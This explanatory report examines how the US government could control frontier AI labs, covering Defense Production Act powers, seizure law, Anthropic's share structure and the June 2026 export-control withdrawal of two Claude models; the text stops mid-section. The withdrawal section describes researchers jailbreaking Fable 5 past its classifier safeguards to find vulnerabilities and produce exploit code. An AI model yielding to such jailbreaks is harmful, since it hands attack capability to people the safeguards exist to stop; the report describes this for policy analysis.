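# Government control of frontier AI labs and its effect on their commercial businesses

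## What government control of an AI lab means and which businesses it would touch

Government control of AI labs means the powers a state can use to direct the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The three leading labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). All three sell their models to the public and to other companies, so a government that controls a lab also controls, to some degree, a large commercial business.

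Until recently, the idea of nationalising a frontier AI lab came up mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) brought it into ordinary politics in early 2026. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military work. The contract dispute raised the wider question of who decides what a frontier model may do.

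### From purchasing pressure to ownership

Most of the ways a government can steer an AI lab fall well short of nationalisation. The table lists these forms of control roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the government decides | What the lab still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing pressure | Whether agencies buy the lab's models, and on what terms | Everything, if it can afford to lose the contracts |
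| Testing before release | Which tests officials run on a new model before the public gets it | Whether and when to release |
| Power to block releases | Whether, when and to whom a model goes on sale | Research, prices, hiring |
| Shareholding or golden share | Its share of the votes, or a veto over certain decisions | Daily management |
| Compelled production | Which orders the lab fills first | How it fills them, and what it does with spare capacity |
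| Forced merger | Which labs exist and who works in them | Whatever the merger terms leave open |
| Outright ownership | Budget, management, products and prices | Whatever the state delegates |

The first five are forms of partial control, in which the state decides some matters while the lab stays mostly private. In a full takeover, the state owns the lab or directs all its main decisions. A forced merger is usually part of a national project, a single government-led programme to develop frontier AI. Such a merger could leave the shares privately owned and still end the competition that now sets prices and launch dates.

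Purchasing pressure can hurt a lab more than its place in the table suggests. If the Pentagon finds that a company endangers national security, it can declare the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work. The company could then lose sales to defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon.

Government testing of a model affects a lab's business very differently from government power to block its release. If officials get 30 days to test a model, the lab can build that time into its schedule. But if the lab needs permission to release the model, neither the lab nor its customers know the launch date.

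Shareholdings are the hardest to rank. A government with five percent of the shares and no special rights has less say than an official who can stop a launch, but a golden share, a small holding that carries a veto, may give the government more. The case for ranking shareholdings high is that they last. A contract expires and a court can strike down an emergency order, but a shareholder stays until it sells. The US government has grown used to holding shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 20 private companies in which the White House has shares, golden shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later), though Fortune (2026) calls that figure contested.

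The government can compel production under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise government orders and direct the allocation of goods for national defence. It has so far used the act lightly on AI. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's 2023 executive order invoked it to make developers share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. Using it to claim a lab's output would leave less for paying customers, because a lab has limited computing capacity for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users.

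### Owning a lab and controlling it

A government could own much of an AI lab without controlling it, or the reverse. Anthropic's share structure illustrates the first case. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. A government that bought ordinary Anthropic stock would get a claim on the profits but little say over which models the company releases, unless it also changed that arrangement.

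In 2024, Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, described the opposite case, control without ownership, which they called "soft nationalization". They expected the government to add one lever of control after another as its security worries grew, and to nationalise labs fully only as a last resort. They sketched thirteen groups of levers, including oversight of management, limits on customers, limits on deployment, personnel rules and shareholdings. They argued against the then popular picture of a new Manhattan Project, in which the state brings all frontier research into a single project, because the companies were too large to buy, the labs inside the biggest of them were too entangled with the rest of the business to separate cleanly, and American policymakers were too attached to private competition. In their view, the state mostly wants control over uses that matter for security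 and has little reason to take on the legal and political burden of owning a company.

Two years later, the forecast has been broadly right. The labs remain private, and government pressure on them has come in steps, most of them driven by security concerns. The Cairo Review wrote in June 2026 that "soft nationalization is already underway" and that the dispute had moved from who owns the labs to who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

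The details have been less accurate. Cheng and Katzke expected the US government, by default, to avoid holding back American AI development, and to control commercial uses less than military ones. In June 2026 the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, one of them a product for the general public. It also acted sooner than in their scenarios, which were meant only as illustrations and put a low level of control in 2027 and a medium level in late 2029.

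Their case against full nationalisation also relies on cost, legal trouble and a dislike of state ownership, all obstacles that the government could push through if it were willing. These matter a lot while officials regard AI as an important industry, but they would matter much less if officials came to believe that a lab was about to build something that could decide a war. The events of 2026 cannot settle that point, because none of them put the government under that kind of pressure.

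### How the labs earn their money

The labs sell their models' answers through several channels. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a better version of a free chatbot. Software developers pay by the amount of text to have their own programs send requests to the lab's computers and receive the model's replies. Larger organisations sign enterprise contracts for staff accounts with added security and support. The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also offer the models in their own catalogues. Amazon, for example, sells Claude to its business customers through a service called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026).

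Advertising is the newest source of revenue and the least evenly spread across the labs. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, while Google has relied on advertising for most of its history. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no plan to sell any.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have different mixes of customers. Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic has grown mainly by selling to companies. Its programming tool, Claude Code, went on public sale in mid-2025 and was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Government control of consumer chatbots would therefore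 hurt OpenAI first, while Anthropic would be the first to suffer if control frightened corporate buyers.

Anthropic's accounts are the most open of the three because it has filed to go public. Rijo reports that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) put its annualised revenue near $47 billion in May, 47 times the level of early 2025. The two figures are consistent because the second is run-rate revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year, and Anthropic is growing so fast that its latest month's revenue is far higher than its monthly average.

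Accounting differences also affect revenue comparisons between labs. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Futurum Group. If the bill were $100 and the cloud company kept $20 (an invented split), Anthropic would report $100 of revenue, while a company that counts only what it keeps would report $80.

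The labs' revenue is a poor guide to their profit. In June, Fortune described the leading labs as burning tens of billions of dollars a year, with Anthropic a partial exception. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's first-half cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion, but puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. By Rijo's count, Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Amazon is also a large shareholder, with a stake that outside estimates put in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage. A government that took control of Anthropic would immediately become a debtor and a supplier to all three cloud companies.

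Google DeepMind is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has no shares or customers of its own. People who use Gemini are Google's customers, whether they reach it through the app, the search engine, office software or Google's cloud service. A government could buy a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic directly. To own part of Google DeepMind, it would have to buy into all of Alphabet, including the advertising business, or separate the lab from Alphabet and work out what Google's products should run on afterwards. Blocking a release requires no change of ownership and works on all three labs alike.

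### Why a model loses its value within months

A frontier model earns most when it is new. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark", and a rival's launch can push a model out of the category even if the model itself hasn't changed. In 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and had released the related Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by June, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June.

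Customers who pay per request can easily switch to the best model, since cloud catalogues list competing models together and a developer may need to change only a few lines of code. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, put pressure on prices below the frontier. A company that hosts one has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of computing. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American release rule would not apply to them.

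The lab has already spent the training money, whether or not the model sells. It is uncertain how many months the lab can charge high prices before the next launch, and a delay is expensive because it uses up some of those months. A 30-day hold would take away a sixth of the time for a model that would have led the market for six months, or a third for one that would have led for three. These figures are illustrative and assume that rivals keep advancing while the lab waits. A rule that held back every lab equally would do less damage to each, at least against domestic competition.

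Customer relationships lose value more slowly than models do. A subscriber with two years of saved conversations does not leave over a small gap in quality, a bank that has approved one supplier will take its time approving another, and Google can put Gemini in front of people who never chose it. But these advantages last only as long as the lab keeps producing new models, so a state that seized a lab and merely kept its current models running would own something whose market value was already falling. Anthropic's central plan, in Mowshowitz's reading, is to have AI help build its own successors, and the company warns investors in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

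### Who wants the government in charge

One group wants public ownership for democratic reasons. Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, that a technology this dangerous and this threatening to people's jobs should not belong to a handful of very rich men. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. He answered in a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. Others in this group have milder proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, would limit the public's share to half. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the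 two companies only if investors lose faith in them.

The national-security case for government control rests more on military need than on who owns the shares. It holds that once the military depends on a model, no supplier can keep a veto over lawful uses of it. Some of the best-known statements of this view come from executives who say they expect government control. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in March 2026 that an industry that takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses the military is inviting nationalisation. It also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman musing that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", AGI being AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a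 milder idea that Altman was reportedly floating in July, that leading AI companies should each give the government five percent of their shares.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the company, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, nobody knows in advance which products and business models will work, and markets let companies find out by trying and often failing. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, which would limit experimentation to what officials could imagine or defend. Thierer adds that the history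 of state control over communications technology shows dangers to free speech as well as to innovation. He prefers to address the problems that worry advocates of nationalisation with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The argument is strongest against a government that runs a lab or favours one. It is weaker against a small non-voting stake, which doesn't require officials to choose a technical approach, though a government that profits from one lab has a motive to treat it leniently and its rivals harshly. The argument also leaves much of the security problem unsolved. A general tax gives no one the power to quickly stop the release of a model that might help criminals break into hospitals. Rules that apply to everyone might, but a rule strong enough to stop a release is itself a form of government control, and people would then disagree about who writes it and whether a court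 can review it.

### What Washington controls in December 2026

Formally, the US government has very little control over AI labs. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which labs may give officials access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Basu (2026) summed up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "police yourselves". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October and told the labs to report incidents.

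In the latest step, on 3 December, the White House published dates for the accord's promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. They aim to set minimum internal standards and have an independent committee of each board carry out a review by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

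In practice, the government has gone further than its own documents. The Pentagon began a legal and political fight with Anthropic in February, and in August the administration was still trying in federal court to label the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the result licensing in all but name. That description fits the summer's events, but the autumn's pledges concern the labs' internal arrangements and give officials no new say over launches.

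The administration has made much less use of stronger forms of control. It has discussed taking stakes in AI labs but has not announced one in any of the three, and it has neither forced a merger nor used the Defense Production Act to claim a lab's output. The strongest power it has used is therefore the power to block a release. Congress has not expressly granted that power and the June order disclaims it, but the labs take it seriously because they have seen the Commerce Department use it.

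## How a government could take control and what it would have to pay

To go further than blocking a release, the US government would need a legal right either to what a lab produces or to the lab itself. Existing law gives the president a good deal of power over production but almost none over ownership.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the act contains two different powers. One is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order before any other customer's. At an AI lab, the government's requests would go to the front of the queue for the same model that everyone else uses. Defence agencies regularly buy this way, including when they buy software, and the legal basis is solid. The lab keeps its owners and managers and gives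 up only the computing capacity that the order uses.

The other power goes much further, letting the president make a company accept a contract it would have turned down and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. It is otherwise largely untested, and James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

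The legal threshold for using the Defense Production Act (DPA) is low. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must deem the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The chips that run AI models are scarce, so an order for computing capacity would fit the act better than an order for a trained model, which can be copied for almost nothing.

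Lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to make something it doesn't already make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think it can. Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and didn't. The act's own regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers under vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

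A lot therefore depends on what counts as a new product. If the government wanted Claude without the contract terms that rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, it would argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording on conditions arguably favours the government here.

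An order to retrain Claude so that the model itself stops refusing would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the act's definition of services does cover the "development" of critical technology. In the closest analogous case, a federal magistrate in New York declined to force Apple to help the government unlock an iPhone, though the government was relying on a weaker law. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are a form of speech, which the government may not compel, but courts haven't settled that question.

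*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the president could avoid this dispute by allocating computing instead of models. An order could direct so much computing to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would stay private but have only their existing models to sell, which could ruin their businesses because a frontier model earns most when it is new. A literal reading of the act seems to allow such an order, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Any payment for the computing would go to the owners of the data centres, which for OpenAI and Anthropic are often cloud companies.

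A company that ignores an order under the act risks criminal penalties. It would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Often the threat will be enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, and by the Friday of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a supply-chain risk designation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

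The act will also expire soon, on 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it. The autumn's stopgap funding bill extended it from 30 September, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so another renewal is likely, but it has let the powers lapse twice in the past forty years, most recently in late 2025.

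In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a five-year renewal bill that would make Title I harder to use against a lab. The president could invoke Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

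### Seizure, the steel mills and Congress

None of these orders makes the government an owner. The 1950 act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse. Congress also dropped the act's powers over wages, labour disputes and consumer loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

A president who seized a lab without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the majority that such an order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, and that this one had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered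 and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes.

Later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, under which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies what Congress wants. Seizing a lab by presidential order alone would probably fall close to the weakest case, since Congress has written detailed rules for directing industry and has dropped the one that allowed requisitioning. A president could argue that a model able to decide a war matters more than a steel strike, but Truman lost even though he could point to an actual war.

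Losing in court might matter less to the government now than it did in 1952, when the steel companies got their mills back in working order in under two months. In that time at an AI lab, officials could copy a model's weights (its trained parameters), and a court would find it very hard to make sure that no copy remained.

A new act of Congress would give the government clear authority to take control. Congress could approve the takeover of a whole lab, or of something smaller, such as a copy of the weights for military use, and let the lab keep selling its products. So far it has shown little interest. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which the Cairo Review treats as an early sign of contingency planning.

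The government would have to pay even if Congress authorized the takeover, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for taking private property. Courts make the final decision on the amount, and they usually use fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

### Shares by agreement

If a company gives the government shares voluntarily, the government avoids a lawsuit and most of what it would otherwise have to pay. Its rights depend on the terms, which can range from a claim on dividends alone to a veto or a board seat. The business operates much as before.

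The administration has bought company shares on thin legal authority. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting it in line to become the company's largest shareholder. The Pentagon relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that allows financial incentives but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, doesn't explicitly mention shares. The House's bill to renew the act would bar the government from using it to take stakes of 15% or more, allow purchases only in companies that can't raise private money on reasonable terms, and require the government to sell as soon as commercially feasible. Anthropic would be very unlikely to meet the second condition, since it has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count.

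The idea of public shareholdings in AI labs came largely from OpenAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman first pitched it to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested setting up a "Public Wealth Fund" through which all Americans would share in the gains from AI. Under the plan then under discussion, OpenAI would donate shares to start the fund, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

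President Trump took up the idea publicly on 5 June, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes him as wanting to create "almost a partnership with the American public", and The Next Web reported that he suggested Americans might receive company dividends. Five days later he said he would soon invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss it.

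Senator Sanders had announced a compulsory version that same week. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would put a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have votes and board seats, and eventually send money to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that Altman told Sanders he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support 50%. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

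The two plans differ as much legally as financially. The government doesn't have to compensate a donor, but under Sanders's plan the owners would be taxed and get nothing in return. Shareholders would therefore argue that the tax is really a seizure of their property, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Neither argument is sure to win, but together they could keep the shares in litigation for years.

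A person familiar with the matter said in June that Anthropic wasn't in talks with the administration about shares, Tech Times reported. Anthropic's October filing shows that it has since put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund of its own. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a stake of the same percentage, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

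By early December the government still owned no shares in any of the three labs, and Congress hadn't passed Sanders's bill. But a stake remains financially attractive. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to want the labs to grow.

### A rescue in return for control

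Quartz notes that governments have rarely taken stakes in companies outside a crisis. In a crisis, a company that can't pay its bills has no better offer than the government's. The government lends it money or guarantees its debts, and in return asks for shares, board seats and a say over pay or spending.

A government can pay close to nothing for control of a company that needs a rescue. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded nearly 80% of the company in return. A large shareholder sued. In 2015 a federal judge found that the central bank had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no money because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later threw the case out, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders.

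A lab rescue would probably need Congress, because since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to open its emergency lending to a broad group of borrowers and can't design a loan for one company. The government would save on the purchase but then have to support a business with enormous computing contracts and too little revenue to cover them. Schneier and Sanders want nationalisation in this situation. A rescue doesn't look imminent. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and Google DeepMind has Alphabet behind it. OpenAI is the most likely of the three to need help, but private investors still valued it at $852 billion in March.

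### Could the government take Anthropic cheaply?

For a healthy lab, the price depends on what the government takes. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing all of them would cost $200 million, but seizing 51% would cost $102 million and give the government the same control, since a majority shareholder can replace the directors and the chief executive. The remaining shareholders might claim that the government had in effect taken their shares too, but their case would be weak if the company carried on more or less as before.

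This saving depends on every share having one vote, and at Anthropic it wouldn't work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes two special shares:

- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and elects a majority of the board.
- The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

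Neither share has any claim on profits. Only the ordinary Class A shares and the Class N shares do, and the Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no votes. If the government seized 51% of the Class A shares, it would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for about a quarter of the votes (51% of 49.9%). Sanders's tax would also leave the government without a majority of the votes unless his bill overrode the voting structure.

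Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only the Class T and Class F shares, which together control Anthropic but have no economic value of their own. Porcaro expects the government would have to pay something, because control of Anthropic is valuable, but thinks the compensation might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hopes to sell its shares. The other shareholders would keep their shares. Their claim to compensation might also be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and the company has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

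The founders could try to resist a takeover by resigning. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days, so five resignations might eliminate one of the two shares the government had seized. But the Class T share does not expire, and in Mowshowitz's reading its holder runs Anthropic once enough founders have left. Resignations could therefore give a government that held both shares more control over the company. Taking the Class T share alone would be riskier, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

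The price is harder to settle than control in Porcaro's argument. American courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. The trustees would lose a power that never made them money, so their financial loss would be close to zero. But if the seizure cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company by a fifth, the ordinary shareholders would lose $280 billion, and they would sue for it. The government would answer that it had taken none of their property. A judge might well see the choice of those two shares as a way to get the company without paying for it, and Porcaro accepts that a court could be sceptical of such a novel approach.

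Market prices don't show how much control is worth. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to its ordinary voting shares, but holders of the ordinary shares can't easily outvote Alphabet's founders. The discount therefore mostly reflects the value of votes that are unlikely to change a decision.

Even if the government paid little for Anthropic, it would take on the company's computing commitments, and the engineers could leave. Directors appointed by the government would have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, so investors could sue them if they turned the whole business over to military work. The government would also need authority from Congress to seize two shares, just as Truman needed it to seize the steel mills.

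The same approach might work on OpenAI. A nonprofit that owns 26% of the stock appoints OpenAI's entire board, so the government could try to take the power to appoint directors without taking the stock.

### When a threat lowers the price

A government that plans to pay market value has a reason to frighten the market first. How much this saves depends on what investors expect to receive. Take Porcaro's $2 company again, and suppose investors see an even chance of seizure and expect the government to pay only 80% of the share price on the day. Ignoring interest and any extra reward for risk, the share price *p* must satisfy

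*p* = ½ × $2 + ½ × 0.8*p*

which gives about $1.67. The government then pays 80% of that, or $1.33 a share, and gets the company for $133 million instead of $200 million. Investors feared losing a fifth and end up losing a third, because the fear itself had already lowered the price.

If investors trusted the government to pay the full price on the day, the same calculation would give *p* = $2, and the threat would save the government nothing. So a threat lowers the price if investors doubt they will be paid fairly, or if it damages the business, for example by driving customers away.

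In land cases, American courts guard against this by ignoring changes in value caused by the government's own project. A city can't announce a road, wait for the houses along the route to lose value and then buy them cheaply. If a court applied that rule to the example, it would base the payment on the original $2, and the government would pay $1.60 a share even if it were still allowed to pay only 80%.

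The rule would be hard to apply to a lab. When officials label a company a supply-chain risk or block its product under export control law, they give a reason unrelated to buying the company. The owners would have to show that a plan to seize the company caused part of its fall in value, even though a rival's new model can move valuations just as much. Without documents revealing such a plan, the government would probably still pay much less than the company was worth before the fall.

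### Why Google DeepMind is harder to take

Anthropic might be cheap to seize because its controlling shares have no claim on profits. Alphabet has no such shares. Its Class B stock, held by the founders and other company leaders, carries ten votes a share but has the same economic rights as its other stock. The government would therefore have to pay full value for it, and would get control of all of Alphabet, not just its AI lab.

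If the government wanted only Google DeepMind, it would have to separate the lab from the rest of Alphabet. Google trains and runs Gemini on chips it designs and installs in its own data centres. A separated lab would have to rent those chips from Alphabet or adapt its software to other hardware while developing its next model. The government would also have to keep supplying Gemini for Google's products or leave Google to find another model. Either choice would disrupt those products for their users.

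Compensation for Google DeepMind would be hard to set because the lab has no market price separate from Alphabet's. The government could also have to pay more than the lab would sell for by itself. When the government takes part of a property, it usually owes the owner for any loss in the value of the rest, and Alphabet would claim that every product that relies on Gemini had lost value.

Much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London, where DeepMind was founded. Congress could order Alphabet, an American company, to hand over its British subsidiary, but British ministers could review the transfer under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. That law lets them block changes of control in sensitive industries, including AI, or attach conditions to them, and it makes no exception for friendly governments. A change of owner wouldn't cancel the London researchers' British employment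 contracts, but British courts can't order employees to keep working, and other AI companies in London would be keen to hire any who left.

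## Government power over model releases and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best model off the market without owning shares in the company, passing a new law or paying compensation. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon, and by the end of the evening customers everywhere had lost access. The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's owners, managers and prices did not change, so the episode is a fairly clean test of how one form of partial control affects a lab's business.

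### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, a programme in which approved organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) puts the number of firms with access to Mythos through the programme at about 200, including Apple, Google and Cisco.

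Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier blocked a request about hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still usually get nothing dangerous.

The new model was also expensive at $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), twice the price of Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

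Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had a financial interest in Fable 5's sales.

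### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first publishing a general rule. From that moment, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

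Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

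Both grounds were hard to justify. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it. The second ground concerns a short list of countries, yet the letter applied to Britons and Canadians as well as Russians.

Officials worried that the jailbreak would give people Mythos's full hacking ability, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks. The letter gave no details. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no lab could launch a new frontier model,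 because no lab can yet build one that resists every jailbreak.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it.

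The administration blamed Anthropic. According to FutureSearch, David Sacks said on 13 June that the company had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the matter was easy to resolve. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some outsiders saw the government's action as further punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Chow (2026) notes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had warned that even Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards.

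### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

US export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in Chicago shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

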